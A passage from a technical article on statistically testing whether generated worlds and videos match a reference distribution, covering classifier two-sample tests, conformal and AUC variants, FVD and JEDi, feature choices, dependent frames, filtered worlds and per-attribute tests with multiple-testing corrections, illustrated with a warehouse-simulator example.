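The classifier detected every difference and raised one false alarm in 500 trials, fewer than the five allowed by the significance level. On photographs of facial expressions, it scored 99.7%, against 100% for the all-pairs MMD. These results supported the use of classifier tests in 2016, but they are now mainly of historical interest. Categories of papers differ greatly in vocabulary, and the kernel tests in the comparison predate adaptive and learned kernels.

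### Using the classifier's scores

Accuracy discards information about the classifier's confidence, so a held-out world classified as generated with 51% confidence counts the same as one classified as generated with 99%. Bischoff and colleagues list several alternatives, including the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and one half, and the difference between the two samples' average logits (the classifier's outputs before it converts them to probabilities). The second resembles the witness test of Kübler and colleagues.

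Another common choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a random reference world gets a higher "reference" score than a random generated one, with ties counting half. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the worlds, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't affect it. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) illustrates this with two normal distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart. The best cut-off lies midway between the means and gives an accuracy of about 60%. Moving it by two standard deviations reduces the accuracy to about 51%, which leaves an accuracy test with almost no power, while the AUC stays at 0.64.

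Their conformal test uses the ranking as follows:

1. Train a classifier that scores how much each world looks like a reference world.
2. For one held-out generated world, take m fresh reference worlds and find the share of them that score lower. Break ties at random.
3. Repeat this for every held-out generated world, with new reference worlds each time.
4. Check whether the resulting shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions.

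If P = Q, a generated world is equally likely to land at any rank among the reference worlds, whatever the classifier has learned, so the false-alarm guarantee is exact at any sample size. If P and Q differ and the classifier has learned some of the difference, generated worlds tend to land low, and their average share approaches 1 − AUC as m grows.

Bansal and colleagues also prove that a mediocre classifier raises the average share only slightly above its ideal value. If the classifier's estimate of the density ratio between P and Q has a root-mean-square error of e, the increase is at most a constant times e^(2/3). The proof assumes that few pairs of generated worlds have nearly the same density ratio. This assumption fails when the worlds are described by only a few yes-or-no attributes, because whole groups of worlds then share one ratio. The test still controls false alarms in that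 case.

With m = 50 and 100 held-out generated worlds, the test needs 5,000 fresh reference worlds, but the warehouse designer has only 100. An alternative that needs fewer compares every generated world with the same held-out reference worlds and tests whether the average share is below one half, which is a test of the AUC. Its false-alarm rate is only approximately right in small samples. The designer can make it exact by shuffling the labels of the held-out worlds and recomputing the AUC, without retraining the classifier.

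In an experiment on reconstructing galaxy images of 256 pixels, Bansal and colleagues gradually added bias to a generative model and ran each test 50 times. At 70% of the full bias, the accuracy test detected the fault in 76% of runs, and a conformal test using the same number of samples detected it in 92%. A conformal test with 50 fresh reference samples per generated sample reached 98%. The researchers also damaged the classifier by moving its weights towards random values. With the model fully biased and the weights moved 80% of the way, the accuracy test detected the fault in 40% of runs, and the two conformal tests in 74% and 86%. At 95% of the way, no test detected it in more than 16% of runs, because the classifier's ranking of samples contained too little information.

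### When the classifier is too weak

When a C2ST fails to reject, the generator may be good or the classifier may be bad. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of several Gaussians, a case where the best possible accuracy is known to be 65%. Their neural network scored 50% when it had too few samples, as if the fitted distribution were perfect. It again scored around 50% when it had plenty of samples but too few hidden units.

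They point out that this makes the test easy to misuse. A team that wants its generator to pass can get a low accuracy by putting little effort into the classifier. In ordinary hypothesis testing, a small sample makes it harder to claim a discovery. Here people usually want to claim that there is no difference, and a careless test makes that easier.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, notes the same ambiguity for an AUC near 0.5 and suggests a check. If C is the classifier's estimated probability that a world is a reference world, then for equal sample sizes C/(1 − C) estimates how many times as common such worlds are under P as under Q. Weighting each generated world by this ratio should make the generated sample resemble the reference sample. Suppose 33% of the reference worlds and 22% of the generated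 worlds are set at night. If the weighted night share is still only 25%, the classifier has missed most of that difference.

Agreement between the weighted shares doesn't prove that the classifier has found every difference. The generator that never puts people in dark warehouses has the right overall shares before any weighting, so a classifier that had learned nothing would pass this check. For a stricter check, the designer could remove the people from the dark worlds in a spare reference batch and see whether a classifier trained the same way can distinguish it from an unaltered batch.

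### When the classifier is too strong

Lopez-Paz and Oquab had the opposite problem when they used their test to compare generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, which they had trained on photographs of bedrooms and faces. On raw pixels, every two-sample test they tried, including MMD, separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked. A faint checkerboard pattern left by the generators was enough to tell the two apart. The researchers then ran the images through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and compared its outputs instead, which let them rank the generators.

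A difference in rendering style could do the same to the warehouses. So could an invisible difference, such as hand-built floor plans that place every shelf on a 10-centimetre grid. Rejecting P = Q would then be correct, since the distributions do differ, but the designer would learn nothing about night scenes or people.

Near-perfect accuracy also hides improvements in a model. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians to images of handwritten 1s from the MNIST digit dataset. The mixture's digits looked better, but a strong image classifier distinguished both models' output from real images with an accuracy of 1.0 on about 4,000 held-out images. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the mixture was no better than the single Gaussian.

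A classifier can reach high accuracy even when no single feature looks wrong. If every feature of the generated worlds is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, a plot of any one feature will look nearly right. With independent, normally distributed features, the best possible accuracy is 55% for one feature, 65% for ten and 89% for a hundred, because the classifier combines the small errors. Bischoff and colleagues warn that low accuracy is therefore hard to achieve on high-dimensional data, even for models that seem good.

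When the classifier reaches 100% accuracy on every generator, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing the generators by restricting how sharply the classifier's output can vary, or by using the area under its learning curve. With the second method, a generator scores better if the classifier takes longer to learn to distinguish its worlds from the target's. When accuracy is below 100%, Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend looking at the distribution of the weights C/(1 − C). For a good generator, the weights cluster tightly around 1, while a long tail of large weights indicates worlds that the generator produces too rarely. They also observe that a generative model never matches its target exactly, so any test will reject it given enough samples. They prefer to measure the size and location of the remaining differences.

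### Classifiers and kernels compared

Physicists have studied this choice closely, because they want generative models to replace slow simulations of particle collisions and can often produce as much reference data as they like. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, compared MMD with tests that take less computation and look at one feature or one projection of the data at a time, and found these tests about as sensitive. They included no trained classifier, partly because they worried that classifiers would react to minor differences in generators that still got larger things wrong, making a strong rejection hard to interpret.

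Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) ran the missing comparison a year later in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*. They distorted a reference distribution step by step and recorded the smallest distortion that each test could detect. The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) trains a classifier to estimate the density ratio and uses that estimate in a likelihood-ratio test. It ranked first or second in almost every case. On data with 20 correlated features and 20,000 samples from each distribution, it detected a weakening of the correlations about 19 times smaller than the smallest that MMD could detect. For shifts in the means, the two tests' error bars overlapped. One NPLM test took 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for MMD, and NPLM's advantage shrank on data with many dimensions.

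The comparison doesn't cleanly separate classifiers from kernels, because NPLM's classifier is itself a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. The MMD in the study used a polynomial kernel of degree four, which detects only differences in averages, spreads and other moments up to the fourth. NPLM also trains and scores on the same data, so it doesn't have to hold any out. This is valid because the physicists set the threshold by repeating the whole procedure on up to 10,000 pairs of samples from the reference distribution. Someone with only 200 reference worlds can't draw fresh pairs and would have to retrain on shuffled labels instead.

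Results elsewhere are mixed. In the galaxy experiment, a modern test that combines many kernels without splitting the data detected the fully biased model in only 28% of runs, while the accuracy test detected it in all of them. Bischoff and colleagues shifted one feature out of many and compared 10,000 samples from each distribution. As they increased the number of features towards 1,000, the classifier was the only method that kept detecting the shift, although their MMD used the same bandwidth throughout.

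*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) reports the reverse for small samples. It compared tests on Blob, a benchmark whose two distributions are grids of clusters that differ only in cluster shape. With 90 to 360 samples from each distribution, a random-forest C2ST and a second classifier test, both of which trained on half the sample, had less power than the kernel tests that adapt their bandwidth. The two classifier tests also did worse than the paper's new test in every MNIST comparison.

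The amount of data seems to explain much of the disagreement. A classifier has to learn the relevant pattern from the training half of the data, which is worthwhile when there are thousands of samples and a standard kernel would barely detect the pattern. The warehouse designer has 200 worlds a side, which is within the range where the classifiers did worse on Blob. At that size, a kernel test with several bandwidths is probably the better default, unless the designer has reason to expect a pattern that a small decision tree would find quickly, such as a missing combination of attributes.

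Diefenbacher and colleagues give another reason to train a classifier. It scores each sample, whereas they class MMD as a global measure, which reduces the comparison to one number and can miss a fault confined to a small region. This slightly overstates the contrast, because MMD's witness function also gives every world a value, but the classifier's density ratio works better for rare worlds.

### People as classifiers

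Human raters can replace the classifier. In the usual design, a rater sees a real clip and a generated one side by side and tries to pick the real one. If the clips are independent draws and raters pick whichever looks more real to them, the share of correct answers estimates the AUC. This share is not directly comparable to accuracy on single clips. Under a simple model in which the clips' apparent realism is normally distributed, 58% on pairs corresponds to about 56% on single clips.

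Human raters usually get no labelled examples to learn from, so they can judge whether a clip looks real but not whether the generator produces the right mix of scenes. Suppose a third of the reference warehouses are at night but only a fifth of the generated ones are. A trained classifier can reach almost 57% accuracy by labelling every dark warehouse "reference" and every bright one "generated". A rater shown a dark warehouse beside a bright one has no reason to pick either as the reference.

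Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, ran a study of this kind on GameNGen, a neural network that simulates the video game DOOM. They showed ten raters 130 short clips of the simulation next to clips of the real game. The raters picked the real game 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% of the time for 3.2-second clips. Whether 58% is distinguishable from chance depends on the number of answers. If the 130 clips were split evenly between the two lengths and each was judged once, there would be 65 answers for the 1.6-second clips and the one-sided p-value would be about 0.10. If all ten raters judged all of those clips, there would be 650 answers and the p-value would be far below 0.001, even though answers from the same rater or about the same clip aren't fully independent.

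In 150 further comparisons, the raters saw three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, by which time errors could have built up. They were right 50% of the time. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, so the result is compatible with guessing and, barely, with the 58% from the first round. If the true rate were 58%, a study of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance more than a third of the time.

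The clips were also too short to reveal one of GameNGen's main weaknesses. The model has access to only a little over three seconds of past play, so a player can return to a place and find it changed, which a three-second clip can hardly show. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the simulation's limitations, could often identify the real game after playing for a few seconds. In C2ST terms, they were a stronger classifier than the raters, who had little to look at and could not choose the actions.

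Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, asked 13 participants to distinguish real videos of robot arms handling objects from videos by several generative models. They then correlated each model's score on their benchmark with how often the model fooled people. The correlation was 0.68 for the overall score, 0.87 for video quality and 0.75 for physical plausibility. The paper's headline correlation of 0.93 comes from a different study, in which 15 experts rated more than 1,200 videos, so it doesn't measure how well people can tell real videos from generated ones.

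The main results cover nine models. If the correlation of 0.68 was computed from those nine, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.03 to 0.93. Even a precisely estimated correlation would only show that the benchmark ranks models much as people do. The study would need to report a model's own detection rate, and the number of answers used to calculate it, to show how close that model comes to passing for real.

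Fan and colleagues also replaced the human judge with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a robot's actions from video and was trained only on real recordings. They ran the inferred actions on a real robot for nine tasks. Actions inferred from the videos of Hailuo, a commercial generator and one of the best at fooling the participants, succeeded 2.5% of the time. The rate for WoW-wan, a model trained on robot data, was 41%. The paper gives no success rate for actions inferred from real videos, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the generated videos and how much to the inverse dynamics model. Still, both generators were tested with the same network and tasks, and the large gap between them shows that a video can look real to people while containing movements that a robot can't use.

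## Which features of a world the test compares

Hailuo's videos fooled people but contained movements that a real robot could rarely use. The same generator can therefore pass or fail, depending on which features the test compares. The feature map φ defines those features by turning a world w into numbers φ(w), and every kernel or classifier works only on those numbers.

φ(P) denotes the distribution of the features when worlds come from P. The test's null hypothesis is φ(P) = φ(Q), which is weaker than P = Q. If φ(P) = φ(Q), a valid test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time, however much the worlds differ, and a richer kernel or a larger sample doesn't change that. The same limit applies to classifiers, whose best possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance (TV) between φ(P) and φ(Q). This distance can't exceed the TV between P and Q, because any rule that uses only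 the features is also a rule about worlds.

A feature map that discards information can still make the test more powerful. For the generator that never puts people in dark warehouses, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. If φ records only whether a world is both dark and contains a person, TV drops to 0.1, because 10% of worlds on one side have this feature and none on the other do. With 200 worlds a side, a test of proportions detects that difference over 99% of the time, while the exact-match kernel, which used both attributes in full, detected the generator's error about 95% of the time. The narrower map does better because it removes most of the noise, though it also halves the difference. The designer has to pick such a feature before looking at the worlds under test, since trying many combinations and keeping the one with the largest difference would produce false alarms.

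### World parameters

With a symbolic generator, φ can read features directly from the configuration file. This is exact, takes little compute, and reveals wrong rates and missing combinations without rendering or labelling errors. But it misses everything that happens between the file and the finished world. For example, the file may list the lamps as off while a skylight brightly lights the floor, or it may place the box that the robot must fetch behind a gate that never opens.

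Parameters can also be awkward to compare. *SceneGen* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a neural generator of traffic scenes, describes each road user by eight numbers: its class, two for position, three for width, length and heading, and two for velocity. Scenes contain different numbers of road users, so their descriptions differ in length, and the same scene can be listed in many orders. SceneGen always lists road users from left to right and top to bottom. Without such a convention, a test could reject merely because the reference warehouses had their shelves listed by row and the generated ones by distance from the door.

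A neural generator's prompt and random seed have no counterpart in a hand-built warehouse, so they can't serve as features.

### Scene statistics

Scene statistics are summaries computed from the finished world, such as the number of pallets per 100 square metres or the spread of aisle widths. They are easy to interpret, and they work for any generator whose objects a program can locate. They don't capture features the designer didn't think to measure, and testing them one at a time also misses differences in how features combine.

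Tan and colleagues compared generated traffic with recordings from self-driving cars in this way. For each scene they computed the distribution of road users' classes, sizes, speeds and headings. Their kernel is a Gaussian function of the total variation distance between two scenes' distributions, so two scenes count as similar if they have a similar mix, whatever the number of vehicles. They also computed MMD on deep features, taken from a network trained to forecast motion. These are the results for three of their six generators on a dataset called ATG4D, where lower means closer to the recordings:

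| Generator | Class | Size | Speed | Heading | Deep features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural (hand-written rules) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| LayoutVAE (neural) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| SceneGen (neural) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Of the six generators, the rule-based program scores best on headings and worst on deep features. It keeps vehicles on lane centre lines, so their headings are right. But it can't produce pedestrians, because the maps contain no paths for them, and the heading score doesn't reflect this. LayoutVAE scores best on the mix of classes, but Tan and colleagues observe that it places road users inaccurately on the map, and none of the four scene statistics includes position.

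In *TrafficGen*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2022) include position but compare scenes in pairs. They removed the vehicles from each recorded scenario in their test set, generated new ones on the same map, and computed MMD between the new vehicles and the old, then averaged the results over all scenarios. Their generator's average MMD for position was 0.119 and SceneGen's was 0.145, with similar gaps for heading, speed and size.

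An average over pairs measures how well a generator reproduces the traffic at one particular moment, not how well it matches a distribution. Suppose a third of the reference warehouses are dark, and the designer pairs each with a generated warehouse on the same floor plan and counts the pairs that differ in lighting. A perfect generator also makes a third of its warehouses dark, independently of the reference, so 44% of the pairs differ. A generator that never makes a dark warehouse scores better, because only 33% of its pairs differ. MMD averaged over pairs has the same bias, because variation between a generator's draws for the same map raises the average and makes the generator look worse.

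*SCOPE* (2026), which presents a world model for first-person shooter games, also uses a paired measure, the similarity between the features of a generated video and those of its reference video. This measure suits a model that should reproduce the consequences of given actions, but a designer can't use it to check whether a third of the generated worlds are set at night.

### Image and video embeddings

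An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained neural network produces for an image or a video clip. A test that compares embeddings can detect differences nobody listed in advance, such as odd shadows or shelves that all hold the same boxes. The network's training determines which differences the embedding preserves, and the designer usually can't tell from the numbers what the network has left out.

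In *ScenarioNet*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared 1,000 traffic scenarios from each of three collections: recordings by Waymo, recordings from the nuPlan dataset, and scenarios from a procedural generator. They encoded the scenarios with TrafficGen's encoder and plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The procedural scenarios lay clearly apart from the recorded ones, except for two intersections, and the two recorded collections differed only slightly.

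The plot has no error rate, so it is an illustration, not a test. It also does not show a large difference between the two recorded collections. Every nuPlan scenario contained traffic cones or barriers and no Waymo scenario did, so a single yes-or-no attribute would separate the two perfectly. The encoder that Feng and colleagues describe takes lanes, traffic lights and vehicles as input, but not cones.

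For generated video, the usual score is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). Its calculation has three steps:

1. Pass each clip through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, and keep 400 numbers per clip.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real clips and for the generated ones.
3. Compute FVD = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2)), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

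With a single feature, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. No other property of the distributions affects it. Suppose that under P, brightness is 20 in a night warehouse and 50 in a day warehouse, and a third of worlds are at night. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 14.1. A generator that spreads brightness evenly between 15.5 and 64.5 has the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance is zero, even though most of its warehouses have a brightness between 20 and 50, which never occurs under P.

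The formula would capture every difference if the features followed Gaussian distributions. Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Beyond FVD* on 48,501 clips from 11 video datasets, and three standard normality tests rejected it for every dataset. They also point out that estimating the covariance matrix requires many clips. For 400 features, the matrix has 80,200 distinct entries. With fewer clips than features, the estimate is singular, so the data appear not to vary at all in some directions.

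Luo and colleagues then measured how many clips are needed for a stable score. They compared the training and test sets of the same dataset and looked for the sample size beyond which the average score stayed within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. FVD needed 4,350 clips on a dataset of human actions and 4,700 on one of hand gestures. Their alternative, JEDi, needed 700 and 800. JEDi takes its features from V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, and replaces the Fréchet formula with MMD. It also agreed with human ratings 34% better on average. Its kernel is polynomial, so JEDi still compares only moments up to a fixed degree. With 200 worlds a side, the warehouse designer has too few for a stable value of either score.

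### Appearance counts for more than motion

A robot needs a forklift to move plausibly more than it needs the forklift's paint to look right, but Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) gives more weight to appearance than to motion. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) compares one set of clips that has the same distortion in every frame with another in which the distortion changes from frame to frame. Individual frames in both sets are distorted to the same degree, so the sets differ only in flicker, as *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains. FVD was only slightly higher for the clips with flicker.

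The 2024 study also found that carefully selecting videos from a large pool of generated videos without motion drastically reduced FVD without improving the motion. The study attributes the bias to I3D's training data, in which a network can largely identify the action from the content of the frames, for example by recognising swimming from the pool. Using features from large video models trained without labels reduced the bias.

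More recently, *MAD* (Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general video model to driving scenes by having it predict motion first and appearance afterwards, and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model using the same amount of compute. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the new method had a worse FVD (92.8 against 67.2), but autonomous-driving researchers preferred its videos by 29 to 16. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the new method had a better FVD and the raters also preferred it.

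If 29 and 16 are counts of independent judgements, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence for the disagreement is fairly weak. The raters' judgements of which of two clips looked more real also don't show whether either model produces the right mix of scenes.

### Distances without thresholds

Papers report most of these scores without a threshold for significance. *VGGA* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing video for generative models, reports as its main result that its method lowers FVD by 28.1% on one dataset and 37.7% on another. On a third dataset, VGGA has a lower FVD than a competing method (148 against 167) but a higher kernel video distance (16.2 against 11.5), which is an MMD on video features. The paper gives no threshold for either score, so a reader can't tell whether the two really disagree or one of the gaps is noise.

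*Ctrl-Crash* (Gosselin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) computed FVD and JEDi from 200 generated videos of car crashes. One comparison replaced the crash type of the original video with a collision between the filming car and another vehicle. FVD improved slightly, from 375.7 to 372.9, while JEDi worsened slightly, from 0.2949 to 0.3001. Chance could probably account for both changes. The paper used significance tests for its user study, in which 40 people ranked videos from three generators, and could have used them for the distances too.

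Fréchet distances grow as the samples shrink, so a score of 375 is hard to interpret without knowing what two samples from the same distribution would score. A permutation test with FVD as its statistic provides this baseline, and its false-alarm guarantee holds even when the features aren't Gaussian and the covariance matrices are singular. The test also doesn't need thousands of clips to be valid, because Luo and colleagues' figures concern the stability of the distance itself. It may still have little power to detect faults, particularly in motion.

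The reference sample also has to come from the intended distribution P. The traffic and driving papers use recordings of real roads as their reference. If the designer wants warehouses to be dark more often than real ones are, a generator that follows the request will score worse against real footage than one that ignores it, and a threshold wouldn't help.

### Recordings of a fixed exploring policy

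An embedding is computed from a video, but a world that reacts to actions can produce many different videos, depending on where the camera goes and what the robot touches. The usual solution is a fixed exploring policy, a program that chooses actions by the same rule in every world. It might have the robot drive down each aisle, push a pallet, approach a person and return to the starting point.

Such recordings can reveal faults in a world's dynamics, which a still image or a configuration file can't. A pallet may slide as if on ice, or a person may walk through a shelf. But the recordings show only the faults that the policy's actions expose. GameNGen's short memory lets a place change while the player is away, and this is visible only if the policy goes back. If the robot never lifts a box, the test can't detect that the boxes are stuck to the floor.

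The distribution of the recordings depends on the policy and the renderer as well as on the worlds. If people steered the robot through the reference warehouses and a script steered it through the generated ones, a classifier could tell the samples apart by how smoothly the robot turns. Technical settings can also make the samples distinguishable. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found FVD is very sensitive to details such as the level of JPEG compression. Both samples therefore need the same policy, starting rule, clip length, resolution, frame rate and file format.

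Using the same renderer is harder when the reference worlds run in a simulator and the generator is a neural network that draws its own frames. One option is to convert both kinds of video into a form that leaves out texture. For training, Rahimi and colleagues used existing detection software to turn driving videos into moving skeletons of cars, people and lane lines on a black background. A test could use the same conversion as its feature map. It would remove much of the difference in rendering style, though the detectors may make more mistakes on one kind of video than on the other. It would also remove some content, since Rahimi and colleagues note that their skeletons leave out traffic lights and signs.

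### Scores of a fixed panel of agents

The designer can also let several trained agents attempt the task in every world and use their scores as the features. A panel of five agents turns each warehouse into five numbers. Since these scores depend on layout, physics, task and reward, they can expose a fault that makes a world too easy or impossible, even if the world looks normal. They miss any difference that doesn't affect how these agents score. If every agent fails in every world, all the scores are zero and the test can't detect any difference.

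An agent's scores are a noisy measure of any attribute that can be checked directly. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of day worlds and 50% of night worlds, and the generator sets 22% of its worlds at night instead of the intended third. The agent's overall success rate rises from 76.7% to 81.2%. With 200 worlds from each distribution and one attempt per world, a test on the scores at the 5% level detects this difference about 20% of the time. A test that compares the shares of night worlds detects the mismatch about 70% of the time. Averaging many attempts in each world raises the score test's detection rate towards 70%.

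The choice of agents matters too. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, measures how well a world model imitates an existing environment. A trained agent first plays in the real environment, then plays again while seeing the world model's predicted frames instead of the real ones. Its actions still take effect in the real environment. The score is the share of its original return that the agent keeps.

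This compares a model with one environment at a time, so it doesn't test a distribution of worlds, but two of its rules also apply to a panel. First, the agents must be fixed before anyone looks at the generator, because an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid the regions where the model is wrong and still score high. Second, the agents must be competent because, as Reka points out, an agent that acts at random gets the same returns whatever it observes.

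### One world is one observation

Recording 1,000 frames in each of 200 warehouses gives 200,000 frames but only 200 independent observations. If the lighting stays the same throughout a recording, the 999 frames after the first add no information about how often the generator makes night worlds.

Treating the frames as independent produces far too many false alarms. Suppose both samples come from the same distribution, with a third of the worlds at night. A test that counts 200,000 independent frames in each sample rejects when the night shares differ by 0.3 percentage points or more. One extra night world shifts the share by half a point, so the test rejects unless both samples contain exactly the same number of night worlds, which gives a false alarm about 96% of the time.

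Extra frames are more useful for features that change within a world. If any two frames from the same world have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand of them estimate an average about as precisely as ten independent frames. The shuffling still has to keep all of a world's frames together when it moves them between groups.

The designer also has to decide how to combine the frames. One option is to define the similarity of two worlds as the average similarity of their frames. This is a valid kernel, but it can't distinguish a generator that makes a third of its warehouses dark from one that turns the lights off a third of the time in every warehouse, because the pooled frames are the same. Summarising each world first, for example by its share of dark frames, and applying a Gaussian kernel to the summaries separates the two. The kernel that Tan and colleagues used for traffic scenes works this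 way.

Published datasets often have far fewer independent units than scenes or clips. One of the two evaluation sets in *SceneGen* contains 5,015 scenes from only 24 drives. Rahimi and colleagues cut their driving videos into five-second clips that overlap by three seconds, so neighbouring clips share most of their content. Luo and colleagues warn that researchers often cut overlapping clips to make up for a shortage of videos, and that the repetition biases the distance. The safest choice for a test is to count each drive or original video as one unit.

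### Worlds that fail to run

Some generated worlds don't load, and others load but contain a task that nobody can complete. The designer should count these worlds before deleting them and testing the rest, because they may be a large part of what the generator produces.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites for training web agents, in fields such as banking and healthcare. They called a task feasible if a search found a sequence of actions that led to the required final state within a fixed number of steps. On the raw websites, 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Three rounds of automatic checks and repairs raised the figure to 90.7%, and the full method reached 94.8%.

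The definition of failure affects the count. When Zhang and colleagues applied only simple rules, such as checks for broken links, the share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, while the share that people could complete fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

Deleting worlds that fail to run can also change the mix of those that remain. Suppose a generator makes a third of its warehouses dark, but only 30% of the dark ones run, compared with 60% of the bright ones. Half of all the worlds survive, and only 20% of the survivors are dark. A test of the configuration files before filtering would find the intended one-third share of dark warehouses, even though the agent would train on a set with only 20%. The designer should report how many worlds failed, broken down by attributes such as lighting, and run the two-sample test on the worlds that the agent will actually use. The reference worlds have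 to go through the same filter, or the test may detect the effect of filtering.

The published traffic scores also measure worlds after selection. When SceneGen places a vehicle, it samples each property ten times and keeps the most likely value, and it rejects vehicles that would overlap with earlier ones. According to Feng and colleagues, it also has to filter out vehicles placed beyond the edge of the road. Its MMD scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the underlying network makes such mistakes.

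Repair also changes the distribution. If half of the cluttered warehouses have no free path to the box, a repair program can make them feasible by removing pallets. The warehouses are then less cluttered than the designer asked for, so the test has to use the repaired worlds.

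## Tests that locate the difference and watch for drift

If a two-sample test on the filtered and repaired worlds rejects P = Q, the designer knows that the generator doesn't match the intended distribution, but can't fix it without knowing whether the difference is in the lighting, the clutter, the people or something nobody thought of. Ranking the worlds by MMD's witness function or a classifier's scores helps, but someone still has to work out what the worlds at each end of the ranking have in common. Testing each attribute separately shows more directly which ones differ.

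### One test per attribute

For a numerical attribute such as aisle width, the usual choice is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At every value, it compares the share of worlds in each sample that lie at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 45% of the reference warehouses and 60% of the generated ones have aisles no wider than 2.5 metres, and the gap is smaller at every other width. The statistic is then 15 percentage points. With 200 worlds in each sample, the test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 13.6 points, so it rejects here, with a p-value of about 0.022. The designer also learns that the generator makes too many narrow aisles.

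For categories, a chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the counts expected if both samples had the same mix. Suppose the reference sample has 110 day, 24 dusk and 66 night worlds, and the generated sample has 120, 36 and 44. Pooling them gives expected counts of 115, 30 and 55 in each sample. The statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all six counts, which is 7.2, and the p-value is about 0.027. Night worlds contribute 4.4 of the 7.2, so they are the first category to check.

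False alarms become more likely when the designer tests many attributes. With 20 independent attributes, each tested at the 5% level, a perfect generator would set off at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so an attribute is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the attributes are related, but it reduces power. The chance of catching a generator that sets 20% of its worlds at night instead of a third falls from about 85% to about 50%.

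The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms in return for more power. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. The designer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and rejects the first k. Suppose ten attributes give p-values of 0.001 for the number of pallets, 0.008 for floor area, 0.022 for aisle width, 0.027 for lighting, and more than 0.2 for the other six. Bonferroni at 5% has a cut-off of 0.005, so it flags only the number of pallets. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the first four Benjamini–Hochberg cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the procedure flags all four attributes. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain sense. A 10% false discovery rate is usually acceptable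 for a list of things to investigate, but Bonferroni is safer for a check that can block a release.

### When every attribute matches but the combination doesn't

The generator that never puts people in dark warehouses passes all of these tests. In samples of 200 that follow the rates exactly, up to rounding, the counts are:

| World | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Night, with a person | 20 | 0 |
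| Night, nobody | 47 | 67 |
| Day, with a person | 40 | 60 |
| Day, nobody | 93 | 73 |

The totals for each attribute are identical, but a chi-squared test on the four rows gives a statistic of about 30 and a p-value of about one in a million.

Testing every pair of attributes is therefore worthwhile. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 45 pairs, and this fault would still be detected after a Bonferroni correction for all of them. But every pair can match while the full distribution is wrong. Suppose that under P, night, a person and a blocked exit each occur in half of the worlds, independently, and that the generator gets the first two right but blocks the exit exactly when one of them is present without the other. Every pair of attributes then has the intended shares, although four of the eight intended combinations never occur. Ten attributes have 1,024 full combinations, far too many to count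 with 200 worlds, so a joint test such as MMD is better for differences beyond pairs or triples.

In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out the same problem in testing automated vehicles. An earlier study compared generated traffic with recorded traffic by looking separately at the distributions of speeds and of gaps between bumpers. Both distributions could match even if the correlation between speed and gap was completely different. That correlation matters because a ten-metre gap is normal in a traffic jam but dangerous at motorway speeds.

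De Gelder and colleagues instead compare whole scenarios using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the members of one sample must move to turn it into the other. They chose it partly because it can be estimated directly from two samples, while the alternatives they considered require integrating over densities in many dimensions. In the warehouse table, let each change of one attribute count as a distance of 1. The fewest changes that turn the reference sample into the generated one are removing the people from 20 dark warehouses and adding people to 20 empty bright ones. These 40 changes in 200 worlds give a distance of 0.2, whereas the distance for either attribute alone is zero. With numerical attributes, the designer also has to decide how large a difference in aisle width is equivalent to a change of lighting, and the result depends on that choice.

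### An early benchmark: *Failing Loudly*

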